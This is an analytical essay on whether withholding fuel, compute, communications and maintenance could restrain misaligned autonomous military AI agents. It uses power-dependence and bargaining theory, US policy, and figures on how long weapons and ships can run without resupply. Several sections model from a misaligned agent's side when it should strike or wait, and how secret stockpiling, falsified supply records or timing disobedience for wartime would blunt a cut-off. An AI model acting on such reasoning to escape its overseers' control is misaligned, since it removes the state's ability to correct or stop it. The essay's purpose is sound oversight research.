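# Dependence on logistics, energy, compute and communications as a restraint on autonomous military agents

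## What an autonomous military agent needs to keep working

An autonomous military agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out military actions without a human directing each step. It may run inside a single weapon or command many weapons from a data centre. Either way, it needs fuel or electricity, ammunition, spare parts, computer chips and often a radio or satellite link. It does not make these things itself, and people produce, deliver and repair most of them. Here, an input is anything an agent must keep receiving in order to act.

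Dependence on inputs may give a state some control over its own machines. If an agent became misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its state did not intend and would not accept, the state could try to stop or correct it by withholding something it needs.

The United States plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners aim for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command would build and sustain uncrewed forces as well as fight with them, so much of the work of supplying them would fall to the same headquarters.

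### Three kinds of agent

The most familiar kind is software inside one weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and steer itself to them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the human's role in targeting, not the machine's sophistication, so even old devices can come close to full autonomy. An essay from the Hoover Institution gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a drone that circles an area until it finds a target to dive into) that has been in service for many years. Its sensors cannot target people directly.

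A far more capable weapon would take a goal and work out its own route, navigate without GPS, choose the target and decide how to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, concludes that nobody has fielded such a weapon and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. It later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so even specialists evidently find the boundary hard to draw. Autonomy in routine use in Ukraine is limited to software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate. A strike by one small drone still takes three to six people.

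A planning agent would run on servers in a data centre, where it would take in sensor reports, choose targets and assign drones or missiles to them. Its forerunners are in daily use. Ukraine's Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in Donbas, now helps units share airspace, tell friend from foe and analyse live video. The Pentagon made a comparable American system, Maven Smart System, a formal programme in March 2026. It has also pushed AI-powered systems into large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. As of late 2026, software of this type informs and speeds up decisions that people still make, but CSIS expects it to take over the whole sequence from detection to strike.

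The last kind is an agent that manages supplies, deciding which unit gets fuel, ammunition and parts, and when. Militaries already use AI in logistics, as the Hoover Institution essay mentions, but software that helps a supply officer is far less autonomous than an agent that allocates a force's fuel on its own authority. Such an agent would make it harder for a state to restrain its drones by withholding fuel, because another AI system would decide where the fuel goes.

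American rules cover the three unevenly. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out the supply agent and arguably the planning agent. CSIS proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that directs the force. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would similarly extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

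### The five inputs

| Input | Who supplies it | Which agent needs it | Continuously, or now and then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Refineries, fuel convoys and crews who charge batteries; for data centres, power companies and generator operators | All three | Now and then for a weapon, which refuels or recharges between missions; continuously for a data centre |
| Munitions | Arms factories, depots and loading crews | Software inside a weapon, directly; a planning agent, through the weapons it commands | Now and then, after each attack |
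| Maintenance | Mechanics, technicians and makers of spare parts | All three | Now and then |
| Communications | Military signals units; commercial satellite and telecoms companies | Planning and supply agents, always; software inside a weapon, only if the design relies on an operator | Continuously for planning and supply agents; for a weapon, anything from continuously to never after launch |
| Compute (chips and data centres) | Chip makers, data-centre operators and cloud companies, with water for cooling | Planning and supply agents, from a data centre; software inside a weapon, from a chip on board | Continuously for a data-centre agent; for a weapon, once, when the factory fits the chip |

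Once launched, an airborne weapon depends less on outside supply than a planning agent does. It carries its fuel, warhead and processor, and may need nothing more from anyone until it lands. A one-way attack drone never lands to resupply, so supplies can be withheld from it only before launch. A planning agent cannot go long without electricity and cooling for its servers, or a network to carry its orders. It also depends indirectly on everything its weapons need, because it cannot use drones that have no fuel. How long each can run on what it carries or stores has to be measured.

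*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models what a country needs to run advanced AI independently. Data centres need accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models), electricity and water to produce computing power. Building new models takes data sets and skilled workers, who also maintain what already exists. The effect of a cut-off, meaning a deliberate halt or restriction of an input by its supplier, therefore depends on the input. Withholding new data might keep a planning agent from improving, but it would not stop a model that is already running. Cutting the electricity would stop it once any backup power ran out.

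Clancy and Naugle point out that plenty of one input does not make up for a shortage of another. A country with many accelerators can still lack the water or power to run them. The same should hold for a single agent, and this favours the supplier, who needs to control only one input that the agent cannot replace. Moving to another data centre is also hard, because the newest AI cabinets draw so much current and give off so much heat that they need liquid cooling, and many older data centres could not house them without major upgrades. Clancy and Naugle's model is a causal diagram without measured quantities, so it identifies the points of dependence but not their strength.

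The supplier is often a company rather than the state. In 2026, restrictions on Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, affected military drones. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to ensure that nobody, including companies, can without prior approval switch off, weaken or alter AI that American forces rely on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This is meant to stop vendors from switching off systems in wartime, but it also means that fewer people could quickly cut off a misaligned agent. An engineer at the company hosting the model might notice the problem first but would have to wait for permission to act.

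### Denial and coercion

A cut-off can work by denial or by coercion. Denial makes an agent unable to act. If operators refuse to refuel a drone that has stopped obeying them, it will eventually be unable to fly, whatever commands its software gives. Coercion uses a threatened or imposed penalty to get an agent that could still act to choose otherwise. For example, a drone that could still fly might return to base and follow orders because it expects its operators to refuel it only if it does.

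Denial, or withholding fuel, works on a simple homing device as well as on a sophisticated planner, but it is slow because a drone can keep flying until its tank is empty. Coercion, or threatening to withhold fuel, can work immediately, but only if the agent can foresee the cut-off, has a later use for the fuel, and believes that obeying will keep it supplied. Most software in today's weapons lacks this foresight, so for now a state can hardly coerce a drone. Coercion is more likely to work on a planning agent built on an advanced AI model.

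Coercion also does not change the agent's aims. An agent that obeys to keep its fuel can still disobey, and from outside it may look just like one that shares its state's aims. The difference would show only when the threat stopped working. Leverage, the ability to change what an agent does by controlling an input it needs, covers both cases, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

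### When the link fails

Designers can choose how a drone responds to losing its communications link, whereas a drone that runs out of fuel comes down however it was designed. They can program it to return to its starting point, to circle, hover or land until the signal comes back, or to continue the mission. Many uncrewed systems in service do none of these. CSIS says that most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link.

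Military need pushes designers to build agents that continue operating when they lose contact with their commanders. Atherton explained some years ago, in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, that American pilots could fly drones from the other side of the world only because there were no hostile aircraft and nobody was jamming the signal. A capable enemy would end both conditions. Bandwidth is also scarce. Developers working on CODE, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to write software for drone swarms, had to assume that the drones could send no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the human commander. That is the speed of a 1990s modem, enough for a low-resolution snapshot perhaps every other second. At that rate a person can supervise a group of drones but cannot pilot them. An essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks applies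 the argument to the Indo-Pacific, where American forces are preparing to fight without reliable communications.

Whatever lets a weapon keep operating through enemy jamming also lets it keep operating when its own side cuts the link to restrain it. Because a recall order travels over that same link, cutting it may remove the only means of calling the weapon back.

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications degraded or failed. The 2023 version dropped this requirement and has no other provision specifically for semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications. It also has no instruction for designers to prefer returning or waiting.

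More general provisions of the 2023 text cover part of the gap. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may finish an attack on a selected target after losing its link, as a fire-and-forget missile does, but a weapon built to pick new targets after losing the link would not count as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by senior officials only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A drone with a lost-link mode that chooses its own targets would therefore normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, welcomed the new wording on modes as a clarification.

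The directive also limits individual attacks by both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other bounds its commanders intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If it has lost contact, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement. However, a weapon that loses contact while still within those bounds may continue.

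The missing clause probably changes less than it seems to. In the 2012 text it was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review, and a weapon that failed it could still go forward if senior officials approved. Under both versions, then, a weapon could select its own targets after losing its link, with permission. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review.

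One of the department's AI principles, repeated in the directive, comes closest to addressing a misaligned agent. It commits the department to keeping the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Doing this to a distant weapon requires either a working communications link or a person nearby. Under the 2012 directive, supervised defensive weapons could skip senior review only if people were stationed alongside them, and those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Scharre notes that the 2023 version dropped this condition. If nobody is near the weapon, shutting it down depends on the network, so a loss of communications also prevents operators from deactivating it.

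Limits built into the weapon, such as a timer or a geographic boundary, need no signal from outside, though they restrain a misaligned agent only if the agent cannot alter them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends limits on how long and where a weapon operates, along with fail-safe mechanisms and ways to deactivate it. It is unclear whether American policy will come to require more such limits. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 ordered an updated directive within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September 2026, and an annual review after that.

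A state that hopes to restrain a misaligned agent by controlling its inputs needs to know whether this would work at all, through denial, coercion or both, and whether it would keep working. Every agent has some buffer, the time it can keep acting after an input stops, and it may use that time to find another source or another method. The state may also have come to depend on the agent too heavily to cut it off. The people who refuel, rearm and repair these systems can restrain them only while the work needs people.

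## When control of supplies gives a state power over an agent

Social scientists were explaining power by dependence long before autonomous weapons became a concern. Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person, so calling somebody powerful means little without saying over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A, which he wrote as P(ab) = D(ba).

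In this theory, B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B could get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would lose by doing so. A drone fleet that can fly only on its state's fuel is highly dependent on the state. If the fleet gains access to another depot, the state has less power over it, even though the state still controls the same supplies. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left their size to be measured case by case. The theory can therefore rank two situations, but it cannot predict the point at which a given agent would give in.

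The economist Albert Hirschman had applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can stop trading with another has influence over it. The influence grows with the other country's gains from the trade, and with the time and pain it would need to adjust to losing them. A dominant country can arrange its trade so that a break would hurt its partners more than itself, which Hirschman called the influence effect. The supplier's own losses therefore matter too. A large country may lose very little by ending trade that a small neighbour depends on. According to the economist Eichengreen, the book went almost unnoticed in 1945 but has returned to prominence with the study of "geoeconomics".

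Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguishes taking something by force (denial) from making someone hand it over (coercion). Coercion works only if the other side has a real choice, so a threat has to come with an assurance that complying will prevent the harm. A gunman who says "stop or I'll shoot" gives nobody a reason to stop if he seems certain to shoot anyway.

These works suggest four conditions for leverage over an agent:

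- The input is essential to what the agent is trying to do.
- The agent cannot quickly replace it.
- The supplier can bear the cost of stopping.
- The agent believes that obedience will keep or restore the supply.

Coercion needs all four, while denial can do without the last.

### How much the assurance matters

To see how the assurance affects coercion, suppose that continued supply is worth V to the agent and that disobeying would gain it W. Let c be the chance, in the agent's estimate, that the state will cut it off if it disobeys. Let q be the chance that it will keep its supplies if it obeys. Obeying is then worth qV, and disobeying is worth W + (1 − c)V. The agent obeys if

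(q + c − 1)V > W.

Suppose V = 10 and W = 3. If c and q are both 0.9, the left side is 8 and the agent obeys. If q falls to 0.3, the left side is 2 and the agent disobeys, even though the state is still just as ready to cut it off. If q and c add up to 1 or less, the threat fails however badly the agent needs the input.

A misaligned agent has good reason to expect a low q. Once a state learns that an agent has been pursuing the wrong aim, the state will usually want to retrain or replace it, even if the agent has returned to base as ordered. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes this point about legal penalties for AI. An AI company gains by shutting down or reprogramming a misaligned system, and current law allows this. If the system already expects that outcome, the threat of further punishment does not deter it. The same should hold for a threat to withhold fuel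 or compute. Coercion is therefore weakest once the misalignment is known, which is when a state would most want to use it.

### Whether a cut-off comes in time

Denial can fail for a simpler reason, which is that it takes too long. Suppose an agent begins to pursue an aim of its own on day 0. The state needs D days to notice, decide and cut off supplies. The agent can then continue for B days, the shortest buffer among its essential inputs. It needs G days to reach its aim. Denial works only if

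D + B < G.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a state cuts off a fleet on day 3 (D = 3) and the fleet needs until day 4 to reach its aim (G = 4). If the fleet cannot fly without its communications link, it has no buffer and stops on day 3, a day short of its aim. If it has onboard autonomy and two days of fuel left, cutting the link doesn't stop it, and the state has to wait for the fuel to run out. The fleet then stops on day 5, a day after reaching its aim, even though the state acted just as quickly.

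An agent stops as soon as any essential input runs out, so its shortest buffer determines how long it can keep operating once supplies are cut. A fleet with a month of ammunition and two days of fuel has a buffer of two days. If the state can cut off some inputs faster than others, it should compare D + B, the delay before the cutoff plus the buffer, for each input. If a ministry needs a week to get a satellite company to act, cutting the link stops the fleet on day 7, even if the fleet has no buffer for losing the link. If the army can close its own fuel depot within a day and the fleet has two days of fuel, the fleet stops by day 3, so fuel is the better input to cut despite its longer buffer.

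An agent that can replace the lost supply will stop only temporarily, or not at all. Let R be the number of days after the cut-off that the agent needs to find a replacement. If R is no greater than B, the agent never stops. Otherwise it stops for R − B days. A fleet with two days of fuel that needs six days to find more would spend four days on the ground. If the state has prepared for it, that could be enough time for technicians to reach the aircraft and replace the software.

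D, the time needed to notice a misaligned agent, is probably the hardest of the three quantities to know in advance, because it depends partly on how well the agent hides. Engineers can measure a buffer by disconnecting the supply and waiting, though buffers vary widely among real weapons and data centres. Suppose that D is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 days, with G still at 4. The state stops the link-dependent fleet if D is 3 or less, a 60% chance. It stops the fleet with two days of fuel only if D is 1, a 20% chance.

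A state could shorten the buffer by issuing only half a day's fuel at a time. With D = 3, the fleet would then stop after 3.5 days of operations, which is just in time. But it would also soon be useless if an enemy hit the fuel trucks. A military that wants its drones to keep operating when its supply lines are attacked will prefer large reserves, much as it prefers drones that keep flying when the enemy jams their link.

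An agent capable of planning could weaken the effect of a supply cutoff by building up stocks before doing anything suspicious, or by waiting until it needed only a few more hours to achieve its aim. Secret stockpiling is risky for the agent, since inspectors might notice the missing fuel and cut off supplies sooner.

The same inequality applies to threats. If the agent expects to finish before a cut-off takes effect, and needs nothing afterwards, threatening the cut-off gives it no reason to stop. The threat has some force against an agent with a continuing aim, such as holding territory or running a computation indefinitely, because that agent would need supplies after day G.

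### Why an agent might wait

All of these numbers change over time. Emerson expected unequal relationships to be unstable, because the stronger side uses its advantage, which gives the weaker side a reason to escape it. The balance can shift towards the weaker side in four ways. The weaker side may come to want less of what the stronger side provides, or find another source. The stronger side may come to want more of what the weaker side provides, or lose its other sources.

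Ordinary procurement decisions, each of which may be sensible on its own, can reduce a state's power over its military agents without any scheming by the software. Engineers who build drones to navigate without a communications link reduce what the drones need from the state. Officers who spread fuel across many automated depots give the drones other sources of supply. When drones win battles, the army wants more of them, and when it stops training pilots, it loses its alternative to them.

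Political scientists have studied rivals whose relative power is shifting in this way. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have shared. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. In the model, A and B are dividing a pot worth 1. War would destroy a share d of it, and A would win with probability p. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. These add up to 1 − d, so some peaceful division always leaves both better off. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and peace leaves another 0.2 to divide between them.

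Bargaining can break down if the two sides disagree about who would win a war, or if one cannot trust the other to keep the deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces the lack of trust to large, rapid shifts in power, which can cause war even when both sides are fully informed about each other.

Goldstein describes a version with two rounds, in which whoever wins a war in the first round also collects in the second. An invented example shows why the declining side might attack. A state could shut down its agent with a 0.9 chance of success today, while the agent still needs its fuel, but with only a 0.2 chance later. The pot in each round is worth 1, and conflict destroys a fifth of it. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each round, or 1.44 in total. Suppose the agent offers the state the entire first-round pot in return for being left alone. In the second round,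 the agent could hold the state to what it would get by fighting then, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The agent could promise more, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Its best offer today is therefore worth 1.16, and the state does better by acting. If the state's chance were going to fall only to 0.7, the offer would be worth 1.56 and the state should accept.

From the agent's side, the question is whether to strike now or wait until it needs less. Suppose that success is worth 1 to it, and that failure or replacement is worth 0. Its chance of success is 0.1 now, while people still control its supplies, and 0.6 later. If r is the chance that the state replaces it first, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − r). The agent does better by striking now only if

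0.1 > 0.6 × (1 − r), which means r > 5/6.

Even an agent that put its chance of replacement at 80% would wait, since waiting would be worth 0.12. Good behaviour by an agent that still depends on its suppliers is therefore weak evidence that it has the right aims.

A state that foresees this has reason to act first, but announcing that it will replace the agent next month may push r above 5/6 and provoke an immediate attempt. Even then, on these figures, the state would be better off than if it had waited, because its chance of losing would be 10% instead of 60%. Replacing the agent without warning would be better still. Goldstein notes the same danger between states, where a rising power may attack early because it expects its rival to do so.

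The state might instead give the agent something to lose. Suppose the agent values continued service with guaranteed supplies at 0.3, on a scale where a successful strike against the state is worth 1 and a failed one 0. It would have no reason to strike while its chance of success was 0.1, but the same supplies would not be enough once that chance reached 0.6. The state has to offer more as the agent becomes less dependent, so a bargain that works this year can fail later even if neither side breaks it.

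Sudden shifts in power are also more dangerous than gradual ones. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals can often keep adjusting their terms if power shifts gradually. One of Goldstein's examples of a state acting before a rival's power could jump is Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. For a military agent, the jump might come from a software update that lets a whole fleet operate without its data link overnight. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities. A state concerned mainly with supplies could apply this more narrowly by limiting how many inputs an agent may obtain without human help.

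Some bargains also shift power between the parties. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, so Goldstein expects compromise over off-switches to be unusually difficult. Fuel reserves should raise the same problem. An agent that surrendered its stocks to settle one dispute would be easier to coerce in the next, and it would have to trust the state not to take advantage.

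### When the state needs the agent too

Emerson assumed that each side can depend on the other, and defined one side's advantage as its own power minus the other's. When their power is equal, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of control over the other. A state and its military agents could reach this kind of mutual dependence if the state supplies the agents' fuel and relies on them for air defence.

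A state that cuts off its military agent's supplies in wartime also disarms itself. Suppose the agent has a probability m of being misaligned, a misaligned agent left running would do the state harm L, and a cut-off would do it harm K. The state should then cut off supplies only if mL > K. Let L be 100. In peacetime, grounding the fleet for a few days might do harm of 2, so a probability above 2% would be enough. During an invasion, it might do harm of 40, and the probability would have to be above 40%.

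Collecting that extra evidence takes time. In the earlier example, suppose the state could act on day 1 in peacetime but needs until day 3 in war. A fleet with two days of fuel would stop on day 3 in peacetime, before reaching its aim on day 4. In wartime it would stop on day 5, a day after reaching it. The state has the same control over the fuel in both cases, but in war its dependence on the fleet makes it act too late.

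Threats to cut off supplies also become less believable in wartime. In the coercion example, with V at 10, W at 3 and q at 0.9, an agent that put its chance of being cut off at 0.9 would obey. If it thought the chance was only 0.3 when the state was at war, the left side of the inequality would drop from 8 to 2, and it would disobey. An agent that can reason this way would have an incentive to delay any disobedience until a war.

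Rivalry between states makes this power harder to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that countries may start a preventive war if they believe AGI would let a rival dominate them, particularly if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way. A state in such a confrontation would be reluctant to ground its own agents, even briefly, because its enemy might see a chance to attack.

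The most direct remedy is to keep an alternative. If crewed aircraft can cover for the drones, or the state can ground a quarter of the fleet at a time, K falls and the state can act on weaker evidence. A second fleet of drones would help less if it ran on the same AI model, because it might have the same fault. Keeping crews trained for a job that machines normally do is expensive, and militaries often automate partly to avoid that expense.

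Mutual dependence may restrain the agent too. An agent that needs the state's depots and data centres loses something if a conflict destroys them. Salib and Goldstein compare such destruction to a retreating army burning its own crops, and suggest in a footnote that people might build a system to destroy resources an AI wants if it ever took over. They also cite evidence that economic ties reduce violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. These results show that mutual need can discourage violence, but they are a poor guide to how strongly it would discourage an AI, because in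 none of these cases could one side copy itself or retrain the other.

### Deterring or bargaining with an AI that finds its own supplies

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) doubt that threats would work on a powerful AI outside human control. The paper comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI probably would not share those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and "secure its own compute or energy", economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect. They make this argument in one paragraph, without a model or evidence, and allow that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term.

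The idea that a powerful AI would not respond to threats is hard to reconcile with describing it as "self-preserving", because an AI that acts to preserve itself has something to lose. It does not need fear or any other human emotion to respond to a threat. If it can plan the capture of a power station, it can presumably foresee how a blackout would affect its plans.

The argument from independence is stronger. An AI with its own energy supply depends less on the state's, as Emerson's theory implies. But securing compute or energy alone would not be enough. An AI that ran its own power station would still need replacement chips, cooling and repairs, and if the state cut these off, it could continue only until the lack of one of them stopped it. To escape this control completely, it would have to secure every essential input, including the labour that keeps the machines running. Forecasts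 differ on when automation could make that possible.

Military force can also work where withholding supplies does not. A data centre that generates its own electricity still has a fixed location, so a state can bomb it or send soldiers to switch it off. This would be much less effective if copies of the AI were running elsewhere. The Los Alamos claim is therefore plausible for an AI that is both self-sufficient and widely dispersed, but overstated for one that has only secured its own electricity supply.

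Several of the paper's recommendations would help in less extreme cases, mainly by reducing D. Generous and colleagues call for disciplined monitoring, including experiments with rogue AI on a machine isolated from other networks. They want teams and equipment in place before an AI escapes control. They also want more secrecy about detection methods, because AI models now learn about them from their training data.

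Salib and Goldstein agree that threats alone are unlikely to work on a misaligned AGI, but they think people could bargain with it. They start with a game, using illustrative payoffs, in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
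| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0; people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and receive 1,000 each, although they would have received 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

One possible solution is a legal promise not to delete an AI that obeys. Suppose that under this promise an obedient AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500 from its work. The AI then prefers obeying to a mutual attack, which is worth 1,000 to it, and people prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. But this result depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is no longer enough to share, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people need more than 3,000 to keep the arrangement.

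A promise not to delete an agent is also hard to believe, since people could repeal it later. They could even keep to its wording while giving nearly all their computers to a newer model and "starving" the old one, as Salib and Goldstein put it. This is a serious obstacle to coercion through inputs, because a state that controls an agent's compute can punish it without deleting it. The promise therefore provides little of the assurance that Schelling's theory requires.

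Salib and Goldstein's preferred solution is to make trade possible by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI needs computing power for almost any aim, and people own the computers, so it might design a vaccine in return for an agreed amount of compute. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this, but they could not enforce a promise not to seize power, because a successful takeover would leave no court to sue in. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than the 5,000 available from a surprise attack.

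This calculation leaves out the chance that the relationship ends early. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that cooperation needs more exchanges to become the better choice, but this holds only if the discount is small enough. If the state has a chance r of replacing the AI after each exchange, the expected value of all future exchanges is at most 3/r, however long the arrangement is supposed to last. This exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%. The payoffs are made up, and more valuable exchanges would raise this threshold. But militaries replace their software regularly, and an agent that expects to be replaced soon has little reason to protect future trade.

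The closest military equivalent would be to supply fuel or compute in small instalments, each in return for completed missions. This would also keep the agent's buffer short. But the AIs in Salib and Goldstein's proposal keep what they earn and spend it on their own aims. A defence ministry seems very unlikely to let a planning agent spend spare compute as it liked, especially during a war. An agent that already commands weapons may also have more to gain from an attack than the civilian systems Salib and Goldstein mostly have in mind.

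Whether trade could last depends on which input the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein's argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a task than you are. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could complete her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because people do not need AI chips to live and hiring them would save its compute for something more valuable.

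AI agents need energy. An AI short of electricity would gain by taking the supply for itself and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, letting "humans starve in the dark". A state may therefore do well to deny an AI energy, but bargaining with it over energy may be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein add that a very capable AI might end the shortage by helping to develop fusion power, after which chips could become its main constraint again.

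Salib and Goldstein disagree with Generous and colleagues less than it first appears. They accept that an AI powerful enough to need nothing from people would have no reason to cooperate. They also think that people can control weak systems, probably including the software in today's weapons, without offering them anything. Bargaining matters for AIs between these extremes, a range Salib and Goldstein expect to be wide because comparative advantage could keep people useful to an AI long after it had surpassed them. Generous and colleagues suggest instead that threats could stop working as soon as an AI secures its own compute or energy. Little formal work exists to settle the matter. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Salib and Goldstein's paper as a notable exception to an almost complete lack of game-theoretic models of people and AGI.

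Even in their model, trade does not guarantee peace, because attacking is still each side's best response if it expects the other to attack. In a separate paper, Goldstein is more pessimistic and argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AI. One cause is poor information. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and officials who think AI will always be docile may see no need to bargain with it.

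A state and its agent may each misjudge how long the agent can last without resupply. If the state believes that its agent has two days of fuel when the agent has secretly stored six, the state may threaten a cut-off that the agent knows it can outlast. An agent could also overestimate its reserves and resist when it cannot win. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, and regular inspection of an agent's stocks would serve the same purpose. People would have to check the tanks themselves, since an agent that manages its own supplies could falsify the records.

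## How long weapons and data centres run once supplies stop

A small quadcopter runs out of power within an hour unless someone recharges it, while a solar-powered aircraft can stay up for two months. Most of the machines that an autonomous military agent might run inside or command fall between the two. Published endurance figures for these machines vary in quality, because some come from actual flights and voyages and others are manufacturers' claims or analysts' estimates from range and speed.

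The gap between claimed and demonstrated endurance is especially wide for uncrewed ships. DARPA built the 55-metre USX-1 Defiant without bunks, a galley or passageways under its No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the ship's trials, gives a design aim of up to a year at sea without human intervention. Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026) gives a lower figure of up to 90 days. It is a press release by Arc Boats, which is supplying the ship's electrical system. In practice, Defiant set out in early September 2025, covered 1,100 nautical miles (about 2,000 km) in five days, stopped at a naval base, sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and was back in port by the end of the month.

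| Machine | Endurance | Basis for the figure | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small battery drone (DJI Mavic 3) | 46 minutes | Maker's claim, for still air | Battery charge |
| Long-range one-way attack drone (Shahed-136) | About 11 hours | Analysts' estimates: 2,000 km at 185 km/h | Fuel |
| Large uncrewed aircraft (MQ-9 Reaper) | 27 hours | Maker's claim; a longer-winged version flew for 37.5 hours in a 2016 test | Fuel |
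| Uncrewed surface ship (USX-1 Defiant) | 90 days to a year | Supplier's claim in Seapower Magazine and design aim from DARPA; five-day passage completed | Fuel, then machinery |
| Uncrewed submarine (Boeing Orca) | About three months at 3 knots | Maker's design range of 6,500 nautical miles | Battery charge after about two days submerged; diesel over the whole voyage |
| Solar-powered aircraft (Zephyr) | 67 days | Flight in 2025 | Batteries, which wear out |

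The Orca submarine recharges its batteries with a diesel generator, which needs air, so it has to come up every couple of days. The Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft, charges its batteries by day and flies on them at night. Nobody can withhold sunlight from it, so to stop it a state would have to shoot it down or wait for its batteries to wear out. The Zephyr is far too light to carry a useful weapon.

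Defiant's endurance figures are hard to reconcile with its fuel supply. Naval Technology gives it a range of 7,000 nautical miles without saying at what speed. On its five-day passage, the ship averaged about 9 knots. If the range holds at that speed, a full tank lasts 32 days. The ship would have to average little more than 3 knots to make the tank last 90 days, and less than 1 knot to make it last a year. It could drift for much of the time, but its computers and sensors would still draw power. Defiant would therefore probably need several refuellings to operate for a year without people aboard, and the state could refuse any of them.

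All these figures assume a full tank or a fresh battery. When a cut-off begins, some of a fleet's aircraft will be partway through a flight and others will be fully fuelled on the runway. The state has to plan for the aircraft with the most fuel, so with Reapers it should expect to wait a little over a day after the last refuelling.

### Thirty days without a mechanic

On a crewed ship, engineers change filters, tighten fittings and clear alarms every day. With nobody aboard, a small leak can end the voyage, so an uncrewed ship may have to stop for maintenance before it runs out of fuel.

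In its 2021 defence authorisation act, the US Congress directed the Navy to run engines for 720 hours, or 30 days, before it began developing large uncrewed ships. The rules allowed no repairs, servicing or other human intervention during a run. NAVSEA, the command that buys the Navy's ships, announced in *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024) that six engine systems had passed. The first to pass was a Caterpillar diesel in Virginia, in December 2023.

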